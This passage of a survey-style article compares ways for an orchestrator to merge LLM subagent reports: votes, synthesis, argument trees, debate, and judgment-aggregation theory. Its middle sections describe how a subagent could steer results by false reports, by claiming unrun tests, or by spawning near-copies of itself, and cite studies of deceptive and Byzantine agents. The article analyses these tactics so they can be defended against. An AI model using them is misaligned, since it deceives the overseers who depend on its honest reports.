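The central agent did about as well as a vote on the five tests with a few fixed options, but it lost many correct answers on calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 61%, slightly below a single agent and 11 points below a vote. The gap was smaller with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 80–83% on school mathematics, compared with 94% for a vote. These models are old and fairly small, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current ones. But the results don't support using a model instead of a vote when answers are easy to count.

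### Merging first and writing afterwards

An orchestrator can keep the fluent summary but take the decision away from the model that writes it. Aghaebe and colleagues tested this on 914 films with about 94 short critics' reviews each. Their method has three steps:

1. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reads each review and extracts the critic's verdict on seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. The method ignores aspects that a review does not mention.
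2. The sum rule picks the combination of seven verdicts that is closest to all the reviews taken together. If several combinations tie, the method averages them.
3. A language model turns each merged verdict into a sentence, such as one calling the script shallow, and then combines the seven sentences into a summary.

For comparison, the same models received all the reviews at once and wrote a summary directly. GPT-4.1 scored the results out of ten. "Coverage" is how completely a summary includes the important opinions, and "contrast" is how clearly it shows that reviewers disagree.

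| Writing model | Coverage, direct | Coverage, merged first | Contrast, direct | Contrast, merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging first made the results much less dependent on the writing model. The two LLaMA models improved greatly, while GPT-5 and the Qwen models covered the opinions about as well either way.

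The LLaMA figures overstate what the merging rule contributed. Some of the models' direct summaries were pieces of program code, so their low scores partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. The comparison was also uneven because, in the merged version, a far larger model had already read the reviews and the small model only had to phrase seven verdicts.

GPT-5's lower contrast score suggests that the merging step itself loses information. If 50 critics like the plot and 44 don't, the merged verdict is "positive", just as it would be if all 94 liked it. The writing model receives only the merged verdicts, so it can't describe the split. In a published example, GPT-5's direct summary includes some praise for the performances in a largely negative reception. Its summary of the merged verdicts contrasts good performances with a thin plot, but includes no disagreement among critics. The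 other models' high contrast scores may therefore partly reflect contrast between aspects rather than disagreement among critics. An orchestrator could avoid this loss by giving the writing model the vote counts along with each verdict.

All the scores in the table come from a model judge. Aghaebe and colleagues themselves inspected the summaries of 50 films and saw the same pattern, but they chose films where the scores clearly differed. Automatic measures of similarity to the website's own summaries varied much less between methods.

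The experiment also provides little evidence about resolving factual conflicts, because a good film summary only has to represent what critics think. No constraints linked the seven aspects, so the sum rule settled each one separately, by majority if the verdicts are all yes or no. The test therefore shows that separating the decision from the writing helps, but it doesn't show that enforcing consistency does.

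Where a constraint does apply, the orchestrator should pass on tied answers as separate possibilities instead of averaging them. In the release case, the three tied answers are (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and their average is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). A model summarizing that average would write that the tests probably pass, the scan is probably clean, and the release is probably unsafe. Rounding the average to yes or no gives (1,1,0), the contradiction that distance-based merging was meant to prevent.

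### Turning prose into comparable claims

An explicit rule can merge only claims that are already in a comparable form, but most agents report in prose. Someone first has to decide what each report claims and which claims across reports are about the same thing.

A fixed list of claims can make compatible reports appear to conflict. If one critic praises the supporting cast and another finds the leads wooden, the extraction step records one positive and one negative verdict on "performances", although both critics may be right. A list can also leave gaps when reviews skip some aspects, which Aghaebe and colleagues name as a limitation of their method.

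Without a fixed list, software has to work out which claims match. A common shortcut is to turn each claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat two claims as the same if their embeddings are similar enough. But "the tests pass" and "the tests fail" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings can be very similar. Similarity helps find claims about the same topic, but software still has to check whether they agree. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping free-form answers by similarity to count votes, but when they tested summaries, they reported the best agent's result instead of a vote.

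A single extraction error can change the outcome. The release case has nine marks to extract, three from each subagent. If the extraction gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, all nine are right only 63% of the time. Seven of the nine possible single misreadings turn a valid report into one that breaks the constraint, so the orchestrator can detect them and reread the original. The other two still produce a valid report, so they go unnoticed. For example, if the extraction wrongly records that B found failing tests, B's report becomes (0,0,0), which is valid. The sum rule then returns (0,1,0) as the only answer, so the engineers repair the tests and never hear about the vulnerability that B found.

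Unlike someone summarising film reviews, an orchestrator writes the instructions for its sources. It can send its subagents a list of claims and ask them to mark each one true, false or no opinion, state which version they examined, and use a free-text field for anything the list omits. Each subagent then converts its own findings into these answers, with the advantage of having seen the evidence, such as the test log. For planned questions, this removes most of the difficulty of extracting judgements from prose, but the difficulty remains for documents that other people wrote.

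### Merging arguments as a middle course

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, merge the agents' reasons by an explicit rule, which keeps more of each report than a list of verdicts does. Each agent draws up a tree with the disputed claim at the top, arguments for and against it below, and further arguments below those. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1. The merge then works as follows:

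1. Starting from the top, compare arguments that play the same role, such as two objections to the same claim.
2. Merge those whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.5.
3. Give each merged argument the average of the original base scores, or the highest.
4. Calculate each argument's strength from the bottom of the tree upwards.

In step 4, supporting arguments with strengths *w*₁, *w*₂, … have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)…, and the same formula combines the objections. If support exceeds opposition by *d*, the claim's score moves the fraction *d* of the way from its base score towards 1. If opposition exceeds support by *d*, the score moves the same fraction of the way towards 0.

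We can apply the numbers in Gorur and colleagues' example to a release decision. Two agents judge the claim "the release is safe", which has a base score of 0.5. The first agent supports the claim because the tests pass (0.8) and objects that the login page accepts unchecked input (0.2). Its tree gives the claim a strength of 0.80. The second agent scores the same objection at 0.7 and backs it with two similar observations (0.3 and 0.1). Its only support for the claim is that the change is small (0.4), and its tree gives the claim a strength of 0.29.

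After the merge, the objection has a base score of 0.45, and the merged observation that supports it (0.2) raises its strength to 0.56. The two supporting arguments combine to 0.88. The claim's strength is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.56) = 0.66. A reader can see which objection counted against the release and how much.

This method is useful when agents repeat one another, because if five copies of a model raise the same objection, the merged tree contains it once. But the software has to recognise that the objections are the same. If it treated the two versions of the login objection as different, both would count, and the claim's strength would fall from 0.66 to 0.54.

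The accuracy results are mixed. Gorur and colleagues tested the method on about 3,300 forecasting questions with older models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Merging sometimes beat both agents in a pair. For example, two agents that were 75% and 57% accurate alone reached 76% together. In another setting, with two layers of arguments, agents that were 75% and 49% accurate alone reached only 37% together. Gorur and colleagues suspect that irrelevant arguments in the second layer caused such losses. Averaging the scores usually worked better than taking the highest.

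Their tests also show that ready-made prose is hard to use. Some agents used news article summaries directly as arguments and classified each as supporting the claim, attacking it or neither. On the larger set of questions, these agents were right only 29–49% of the time, perhaps because news summaries rarely contain arguments.

### Discussion before a vote

In *multi-agent debate*, agents first answer independently. They then read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A final vote usually settles any remaining disagreements. A fair test of discussion compares it with a vote on the agents' initial answers, because a gain over a single agent could come from the voting alone.

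On that comparison, Choi and colleagues found no general benefit from discussion. Voting without discussion had the best average with both of their main models. With Qwen, the difference comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where discussion led to far fewer correct answers. On the other six tests, two rounds of discussion and voting alone both averaged about 73%. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting stayed more than two points ahead even without the arithmetic test. Longer discussions were mostly worse than short ones.

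Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report better results for discussion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. In their tests, seven copies of a model discussed and judged answers for up to ten rounds. Across 22 combinations of model and test, discussion beat the initial majority vote in 15, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points on all six of its tests, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a reasoning test. Many of the differences are no larger than their standard errors, so the consistent gains with the strongest model are better evidence than any single figure.

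After two rounds, the seven judges had mostly become either all correct or all wrong. Unanimity after a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than unanimity among agents that haven't talked. Agents can also pick up one another's errors.

### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. It then looks at all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%.

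In any particular discussion the share can change, rising to 73% if all five answers are right and falling to 40% if all are wrong. But its expected next value equals its present value, which makes it a *martingale*. This holds only if each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it listens to, as it does when identical agents all read one another.

Voting helps in this model. A majority of the five initial answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the agents discuss for one round and answer again before voting, the majority is right 67.5% of the time. The discussion makes the agents more alike, so their votes contain slightly less independent information.

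Hu and colleagues use a different model and reach the opposite conclusion, that discussion beats the initial vote. In their model, each agent considers several possible readings of the question and, for each reading, multiplies together the probabilities of all the answers. They prove that the agents are more likely to be right in the next round if at least one initial answer fits the correct reading better than it fits any other reading than if no such answer exists. Their conclusion about discussion also depends on some further assumptions.

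The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second. Having a good answer is better than having none, but that answer may still lose. Suppose six agents favour a wrong reading and one favours the right one, and each answer is three times as likely under the reading it favours. The evidence then favours the wrong reading by 3⁵, or 243 to 1. When all answers are equally persuasive, multiplying likelihoods amounts to counting votes. Discussion improves on voting only if the agents can tell that the right answer has better support, and Hu and colleagues' six losses show that they sometimes can't.

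### When the better argument wins

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the effect of discussion into three parts. Discussion helps when the agents recover a right answer that only a minority gave, and when they find one that nobody gave at first. It hurts when they abandon a right answer that the majority already had. In one of their tests, the initial vote was right on about 72 of every 100 questions, only a minority was right on 12, and nobody was right on 16. After five rounds and a final judgment, the group was right on 76. The net gain of four could have come, for example, from recovering six minority answers, finding one new answer and abandoning three right majority answers.

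In the same test, at least one agent had the right answer to 84% of the questions before discussion, but to only 76% after five rounds. By then the agents had discarded every right answer that the majority didn't share, so no later check of their answers could have recovered one. An orchestrator that uses discussion should therefore keep the initial reports.

To test whether good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones, Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect reasoning from earlier discussions, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the texts in length. Correct reasoning moved the models further towards the right answer than incorrect reasoning did, for both models and both sets of questions. The urn model leaves out this kind of asymmetry.

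The gain in accuracy was modest. With Qwen3-4B, discussion averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote of 20 answers that used similar compute. Most of that difference came from one subject, moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50% on just 60 questions. Without that subject, the gain is about 0.8 points. In a separate control, a final judge that read only the initial answers added 0.4 points, and two or three rounds of discussion before the judgment added about two more.

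Other replies to Choi and colleagues try to create the asymmetry deliberately. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) starts with more varied answers, so that a right one is more likely to be present, and gives confident answers more influence. The extra influence helps if confident answers are more likely to be right. In the urn example, if each right answer adds 1.2 balls and each wrong one 0.8, the expected share of balls for the right answer rises from 60% to about 63% in one round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains models to criticise what they read, and proves that discussion improves accuracy if this criticism tends to favour the truth.

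Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, use confidence to decide when a discussion should stop. They accept an answer only if more than two thirds of the agents give it and those agents account for more than 80% of the group's total confidence, measured by the probability each model gives its own answer. If five agents agree with a confidence of 0.6 each and two disagree with 0.9 each, the majority has only 63% of the total confidence, so the discussion continues. On harder questions, the method was 2.2 points more accurate than the best earlier methods in mathematics and 4.0 points more accurate in general knowledge. However, confidence scores can mislead, since models are often confident when they are wrong.

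Choi and colleagues tried pulling agents towards the majority instead. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever that answer matched the previous round's majority. This raised the average with Qwen from 73% to 76%, close to the 77% of a plain vote. The change mainly stopped the discussion from undoing the gains from voting.

### What each method costs

Suppose five subagents have already reported. The table counts the additional model calls and how many reports those calls have to read.

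| Method | Additional calls | Reports read |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule, reports already in table form | 0 | 0 |
| Synthesis by one model | 1 | 5 |
| Extraction, explicit rule, then prose | 6 | 5 |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 10 | 40 |

The amount of reading in a discussion grows quickly because every agent reads every other agent's report in each round. With ten subagents, two rounds would require reading 180 reports, while a synthesis would require ten. Hu and colleagues reduce the reading by stopping once the results settle, usually after four to seven rounds instead of ten, and lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy. However, their stopping rule tracks how many judges are right, which an orchestrator can measure only on questions with known answers.

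Holding a discussion only when it is likely to matter takes less computation. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one leading agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. This used about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent and was more accurate than both voting and full discussion in the paper's tests. However, the leading agent doesn't consult others when it is confident but wrong. An orchestrator that already has several reports can use a safer test and start a discussion only if they conflict.

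Even then, the extra accuracy may be small. *HCP-MAD* (2026) combines a short debate with a weighted vote for the questions that remain unsettled. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for a simple vote, a difference of three questions out of 198. Longer debates didn't help, partly because the debaters swapped answers or stayed deadlocked.

What the agents exchange matters more than how long they talk. In the release case, suppose the subagents see only one another's verdicts on the two checks and side with the majority. B is outvoted on the scan and C on the tests, so each withdraws its report of a problem. All three then report (1,1,1), and the software ships with unanimous approval. They could avoid this by showing one another the entry in the vulnerability list and the failing test. But the orchestrator would need less computation to read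 this evidence itself or rerun the two checks.

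## Can one agent steer the merged result by misreporting?

The methods described so far take each report at face value. But a subagent with a stake in the decision, and some idea of how the orchestrator merges reports, may get a result it prefers through *manipulation*, which means reporting something it didn't find. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) says a source has an opportunity to manipulate a claim if its honest report would leave the merged answer on that claim different from its own view, but some other report would make the two match, with all the other reports unchanged. Whether the source has an incentive to use the opportunity depends on what it cares about.

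### Dishonest, faulty and misled sources

A subagent might have a stake in the merged result because it wrote the code under review, or because its training rewarded it for getting releases approved. According to *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, misreporting to steer the result is a problem with agents that have goals and can reason, but not with plain databases, which have no preferences about the result. The agents' computing power makes the problem more serious than it is among people.

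Other sources misreport unintentionally. A faulty subagent may misread a log, and a misled one may accurately pass on a document that someone has filled with false text. The orchestrator receives only the report, which can be identical in all these cases.

The theorems about manipulation mostly concern sources that want the merged answer to match their own findings. Dietrich and List point out that someone can believe a claim without wanting the group to accept it. The owner of an oil company may accept that emissions warm the climate but not want a committee to say so, because the company's taxes would rise. Similarly, a subagent might find a vulnerability and still want the software to ship. If B were such a subagent, it could vote "safe" and win a simple vote on *r* two to one, even though that voting rule counts as strategy-proof.

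The theorems still limit the harm that faulty and misled sources can do, because a rule's result depends on the reports and not on the motives behind them. Dietrich and List prove that a rule defined for every profile of consistent and complete reports is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence and is monotonic, meaning that extra support for a claim never turns acceptance into rejection. Under such a rule, a false report about the tests cannot change the verdict on the scan, and it can move the verdict on the tests only towards the falsehood.

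One bad source can do a lot of damage even under a rule that no source can manipulate. An example is the rule that accepts a claim only if every report accepts it. A source that rejects a claim already gets its way, and a source that accepts it can't overrule an objector, so neither can gain by misreporting. But one careless subagent can still block every release.

### One false claim in the release case

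B's honest report is (1,0,0), meaning that the tests pass, the scan finds a known vulnerability, and the release is unsafe. Suppose B cares only about blocking the release and reports (0,0,0) instead, falsely claiming that the tests fail.

| Rule | B reports (1,0,0) | B reports (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on *p* and *q*, derive *r* | (1,1,1): release | (0,1,0): do not release |
| Sum of Hamming distances | Three-way tie: open | (0,1,0): do not release |
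| Vote on *r* only | Do not release | Do not release |

Under the premise-based procedure, B's false vote turns the majority for *p*, that the tests pass, into a majority against it, so *r* is rejected too. Under the sum rule, the totals for (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) change from 4, 4, 4 and 5 to 5, 5, 3 and 4. The three-way tie becomes a clear win for (0,1,0), which rejects *r*. In a vote on *r* alone, B gains nothing by lying because its honest vote already counts fully against the release.

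After the lie, the merged answer is that the tests fail and the scan is clean, and B believes the opposite on both points. B therefore benefits from lying only if it cares about the decision and not about the reasons. Dietrich and List call such a source *outcome-oriented*, and one that cares only about the premises *reason-oriented*. They prove that reason-oriented sources have no incentive to lie under the premise-based procedure.

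An outcome-oriented B doesn't need to know what the others will report, because under the premise-based procedure, rejecting both checks never gives B a worse verdict on *r* than reporting honestly does, and sometimes gives a better one. The same is true of C. If B and C both do this, the procedure returns (0,0,0) and blocks the release. If they had reported honestly, it would have accepted both checks.

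Dietrich and List prove a general version of this. If all the sources are outcome-oriented and choose strategies that can never hurt them, the premise-based procedure gives the same verdict on *r* as a direct vote on *r*. An orchestrator that chose the premise-based procedure to approve more of the safe releases would then lose that advantage, and it also couldn't trust the merged findings about the checks.

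### Why resisting manipulation costs consistency

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List extend the analysis to cover numbers as well as yes-or-no claims. Their Theorem 2 states that if a rule accepts every profile of consistent reports and nobody can manipulate it, it must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. These are two of the six conditions that no rule can meet all at once when three or more claims are linked.

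It follows (Theorem 3) that for any non-simple problem, such as the release case, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. To resist manipulation, a rule must treat claims separately, which is how claim-by-claim majority arrived at (1,1,0).

A short argument shows why independence is necessary for yes-or-no claims:

1. Suppose the merged verdict on *r* depends on more than the reports about *r*. Then there are two profiles in which every source gives the same verdict on *r*, but the merged verdicts on *r* differ.
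2. Turn the first profile into the second by changing one source's report at a time. At some step the merged verdict on *r* flips, although the source whose report changed gave the same verdict on *r* both times.
3. That source's verdict on *r* matches the merged one either before the change or after it, but not both. If its honest report is the one that leads to the mismatch, it can submit the other report and get its way on *r*.

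The 2007 paper has a more restrictive result for agendas whose claims are richly connected. If the rule must always give a complete and consistent answer, and must be able to accept or reject each claim, only dictatorships are non-manipulable. This applies to the release case only if the release policy, *r* ↔ (*p* ∧ *q*), is itself on the agenda, so that subagents can disagree about it. If the orchestrator fixes the policy, a rule that accepts only the claims every subagent reports as true is also non-manipulable, but it favours rejection.

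The orchestrator can also give up completeness. Voting on *r* alone and the supermajority rule are both non-manipulable. The supermajority rule leaves every claim in the release case open.

### Medians resist exaggeration, averages don't

When merging estimates of a single number, an orchestrator can have both consistency and resistance to manipulation, but not by averaging. Suppose three subagents estimate that a repair will take 2, 4 and 9 days. The average is 5, but the third subagent could raise it to 9, its own estimate, by reporting 21.

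The median is 4, and it stays at 4 whatever number above 4 the third subagent reports. If that subagent reported less than 4, the median would fall, moving further from its real estimate. Likewise, the first subagent could only raise the median, moving it further from its own lower estimate. The second subagent's real estimate is already the median, so it has no reason to misreport.

The median also limits the effect of honest mistakes. If the third subagent reported its 9-day estimate in hours, as 216, the average would jump to 74 days, but the median would still be 4. As long as fewer than half the sources are faulty, the median lies between the lowest and highest sound estimates.

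When the reported numbers are linked, an agent can again steer the result by misreporting. In the earlier GDP example, an orchestrator can take the median output per worker (106 thousand euros) and the median number of workers (26 million), and derive a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. The first expert believes that GDP is 2,900 billion and that there are 25 million workers. By reporting about 27.4 million workers instead, this expert would raise the median number of workers to 27.4 million and the derived GDP to about 2,900 billion. As Dietrich and List note, the premise-based approach protects only the variables the group has chosen as premises.

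### Which merging rules resist?

A distance-based rule can return several tied answers, so whether a lie pays depends on how a source compares whole results. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* considers four measures of a source's satisfaction:

- **Compatibility:** at least one merged answer fits the source's honest report.
- **Full agreement:** every merged answer fits it.
- **Share:** the proportion of the merged answers that fit it.
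- **Closeness:** how few claims separate the honest report from the nearest merged answer.

The main results are:

| Rule | Compatibility, full agreement and share | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance, with sum or leximax | Resists | Manipulable |
| Hamming distance, with sum | Resists if the source's honest report is complete, otherwise mostly manipulable | Manipulable |
| Hamming distance, with leximax | Manipulable, apart from one narrow case | Manipulable |

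All the reports in the release case are complete, so B can't gain by lying on the first three measures. If B is honest, its report is one of three tied answers, but after the lie, the only merged answer is C's.

If B has run only the scan, however, it can gain by claiming to know the test result. Its honest report is (?,0,0), since a known vulnerability makes the release unsafe whatever the tests show. The Hamming totals for (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) are then 4, 4, 3 and 4, so the sum rule returns (0,1,0), in which the scan is clean. If B pretends to know that the tests pass, its report becomes (1,0,0) and the result is again the three-way tie, in which one of the tied answers includes the vulnerability.

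B's lie works by increasing the distance between (0,1,0) and B's report from 1 to 2. But with the drastic distance, any answer that conflicts with B's honest report is already at the maximum distance of 1, and any answer that fits it is already at 0. A false report therefore can't push unwelcome answers further away or bring welcome ones closer.

This protection covers only sources whose goals depend on their report as a whole. If B's goal depends only on *r*, B can copy C's report, which then wins by two to one even with the drastic distance. Voters do the same when they abandon a favourite who can't win.

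Compromise rules are easier to manipulate than majority rules because they keep the result close to every source, including one that exaggerates. Suppose one subagent finds that the first two of three servers are up and the third is down, while another reports that all three are down. Leximax returns that exactly one of the first two is up, which contradicts the first subagent. If the first subagent instead claims that all three are up, every answer with one or two servers up ties, including its honest finding.

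The paper also proves that under any distance-based rule, a source cannot gain on the first three measures by pretending to know less than it does. Under the sum rule, a source that can gain in compatibility or full agreement by misreporting can do so by claiming more than it believes. An orchestrator can therefore ask for evidence whenever a report gives a definite answer. In the example above, B would have to produce the log of a test it never ran.

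### Is it too hard to work out a useful lie?

A manipulable rule may still be safe in practice if a source can't work out which lie will help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a reason to accept such a rule. For example, deciding whether a source can manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Computational hardness is a weak defence for most orchestrators. Hardness results concern the worst cases as the agenda grows, but B has only three other reports that satisfy the constraint, so it can try them all. Even on long agendas, the worst case may be rare. Conati, Niskanen and colleagues develop algorithms for solving such problems in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*. Some lies need no calculation, such as rejecting every check to block a release. A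 faulty or misled source can also corrupt the result without looking for the best lie.

Lack of information is a more useful obstacle. Dietrich and List note that whether people act on an opportunity to manipulate depends partly on what they know about the others' judgments. The orchestrator can therefore collect all the reports before any subagent sees another's, which would make it harder for B to know that copying C will work. This wouldn't help against a strategy that never hurts the subagent using it, and it may not help much if the subagents run on the same model and can predict one another's answers.

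### Adding copies and choosing the questions

The theorems above assume a fixed list of sources and a fixed agenda. *Strategic Behavior in JA* (Botan, 2019) lists ways to influence a result by changing either one, and none requires a false report.

The simplest way to steer the result is to add a source. If a second copy of B joins the release case, the Hamming totals become 6 for (1,1,1), 4 for (1,0,0), 6 for (0,1,0) and 6 for (0,0,0), so B's report wins outright. The drastic distance gives the same winner, so duplication can steer it even though it resists lying. Any rule that satisfies the majority postulate has this weakness.

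A subagent that can start its own helpers could exploit this by having them submit near-copies of its report. If the orchestrator records which model or agent each report came from, it can give the near-copies less weight, as it would with any other bloc.

Removing a source can also steer the merged result. Without A, the answers (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) tie at a total of 2, and all three block the release. A time limit that A happens to miss would have the same effect as openly excluding it.

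Whoever writes the agenda has just as much influence. If it includes both "the release is safe" and a rewording such as "the software is fit to ship", every disagreement about *r* counts twice, and the totals become 6, 5, 5 and 6.

| Agenda | Merged answers under the sum rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q* | *p* and *q* accepted | Release |
| *p*, *q*, *r* | (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | Open |
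| *p*, *q*, *r* and a rewording of *r* | (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | Do not release |

All three subagents report honestly in every row. A subagent can steer an orchestrator that extracts claims from prose by stating the same objection in several ways, because the software may record each version as a separate claim. An orchestrator that sets its own questions in advance is fairly safe from this.

### Faulty and dishonest agents in groups of language models

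One agent that misreports can make a majority vote less accurate than a single honest agent. If three independent agents are each right about a yes-or-no claim 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If one of them instead always gives the wrong answer, the majority is right only when the other two both are, which happens 81% of the time. With five agents, the majority is still right about 95% of the time if one always gives the wrong answer, but only 73% if two do.

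Experiments with language models have found similar losses. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wolf and colleagues on a *mixture of agents*, in which models build on one another's answers. A single deceptive agent was enough to cancel the performance gain from using a group.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* tests groups of agents that have to agree on a value when a controlled share of them are *Byzantine*, meaning they may behave in any way. A decision is valid only if an honest agent proposed that value at the start. The groups failed mostly by not reaching agreement, and less often by settling on an invalid value. Failing to agree is better for an orchestrator because it can see that a discussion has stalled, while a false consensus looks like a true one.

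The structure of the group also affects how much faulty agents harm the result. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarises a study that introduced mistakes into agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Letting agents challenge one another's output and adding an inspector to review it recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. However, planted mistakes may be easier to catch than lies from an agent that knows how the inspector works.

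These results favour an orchestrator that collects reports centrally over agents that talk among themselves. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) explains that in a group without a centre, an agent can't tell from the messages alone which neighbours to trust, so bad answers spread to good agents. The paper proposes that, over several rounds, each agent assess its confidence in the answers it receives, filter them, and refine its own. It also designs which agents hear from which so that faulty agents have less influence.

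Another approach is to give unreliable agents less weight. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) does this without removing any agent from the group. It warns that dishonest agents could also manipulate the ratings in an earlier method, where agents rated themselves and their peers. Scoring agents on questions with known answers avoids that problem, but an agent could still earn a high weight by reporting routine claims honestly, then misreport the one claim it is trying to influence.

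Using varied models helps protect against outside manipulation. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that replacing one vulnerable judge model with a majority vote of seven different models cut the success rate of manipulation from 73.8% to 19.3%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how to make aggregation robust in general as an open question, partly because language-model agents often fail together. A majority vote among five agents can still give the right answer when two are faulty, but not when a false document misleads all five.

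## How do errors spread when agents build on each other's output?

An orchestrator may receive five matching reports because one agent answered and the other four read its answer before writing theirs. The same thing happens among people in an *information cascade*. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that people who decide in turn, each seeing what earlier people chose, can all settle on the wrong choice even though each reasons correctly.

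### How a cascade starts

Suppose agents decide in turn whether a module is faulty, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each agent examines the module and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. It also sees the earlier answers, but not the signals behind them. It then gives the more probable answer, or tosses a coin if the two are equally probable.

1. The first agent reports its own signal.
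2. If the second agent's signal matches the first answer, it gives the same answer. If not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin. Both agents are therefore right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195, and they disagree with probability 0.21.
3. If the first two agree, the third copies them whatever its own signal. Two matching answers favour that answer by 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1, while a contrary signal favours the other by only 7 to 3. The third answer then reveals nothing about the third signal, so the fourth agent faces the same choice and copies too, as do all later agents.
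4. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

The sequence therefore locks into the wrong answer with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. This is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of one agent working alone.

Eleven agents that vote without seeing one another's answers do much better. Their majority is wrong only if six or more of them err, which has a probability of about 8%. The probability of exactly *k* errors is (11 choose *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ, which gives 5.7% for six errors, 1.7% for seven and 0.4% for eight or more.

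The result depends on how agents break ties. In *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), agents follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced, so a cascade starts only once one answer leads by two. The probability of a wrong cascade is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or 15.5%, still about twice the error rate of the independent vote.

A long cascade is much weaker evidence than it looks. Eleven independent "faulty" signals would favour that answer by more than 11,000 to 1. But if the agents answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers and tossing a coin to break ties, eleven "faulty" answers make "faulty" only 75% likely to be right, because the last nine add no information. Two contrary signals from agents that hadn't seen the others' answers would outweigh all eleven.

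Language models also respond to what others have chosen. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated social networks in which each agent sees how many of the accounts it follows have shared a post, then decides whether to share it. Measurements of a single agent's response were enough to predict how far posts spread, but only if they took the number of earlier sharers into account. A wrong diagnosis may spread differently, because sharing a post is not a judgement of fact. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), influence can cause a cascade only if each choice feeds back into what later agents see. An orchestrator can prevent that feedback by collecting all the answers before it shows anyone the results.

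### How a false claim comes to look established

A pipeline can't hide earlier output in this way, because each agent needs it to do its job. The agents also pass on prose instead of a yes or no. A later agent often can't see where a claim came from, and when it rewords the text, it may drop the details that would have let somebody check the claim.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example in which four agents write a financial report. The researcher puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an increase of 8.3%, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the report because it has no source documents and can check only for internal consistency.

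Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher agent's output for 140 questions about company filings. Most were amounts raised or lowered by 15–40%. GPT-4o, judging without the sources, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the final report. Some of that drop may come from figures that later agents left out. In a separate test without checks, only 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final report.

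In Singh and Pawar's model, a false claim moves through four states. It starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. This is a *Markov* model, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state. To estimate the chance of moving from one state to the next, they had a program compare the numbers with reference values at each handoff, and counted the false figures it missed.

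| Handoff | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

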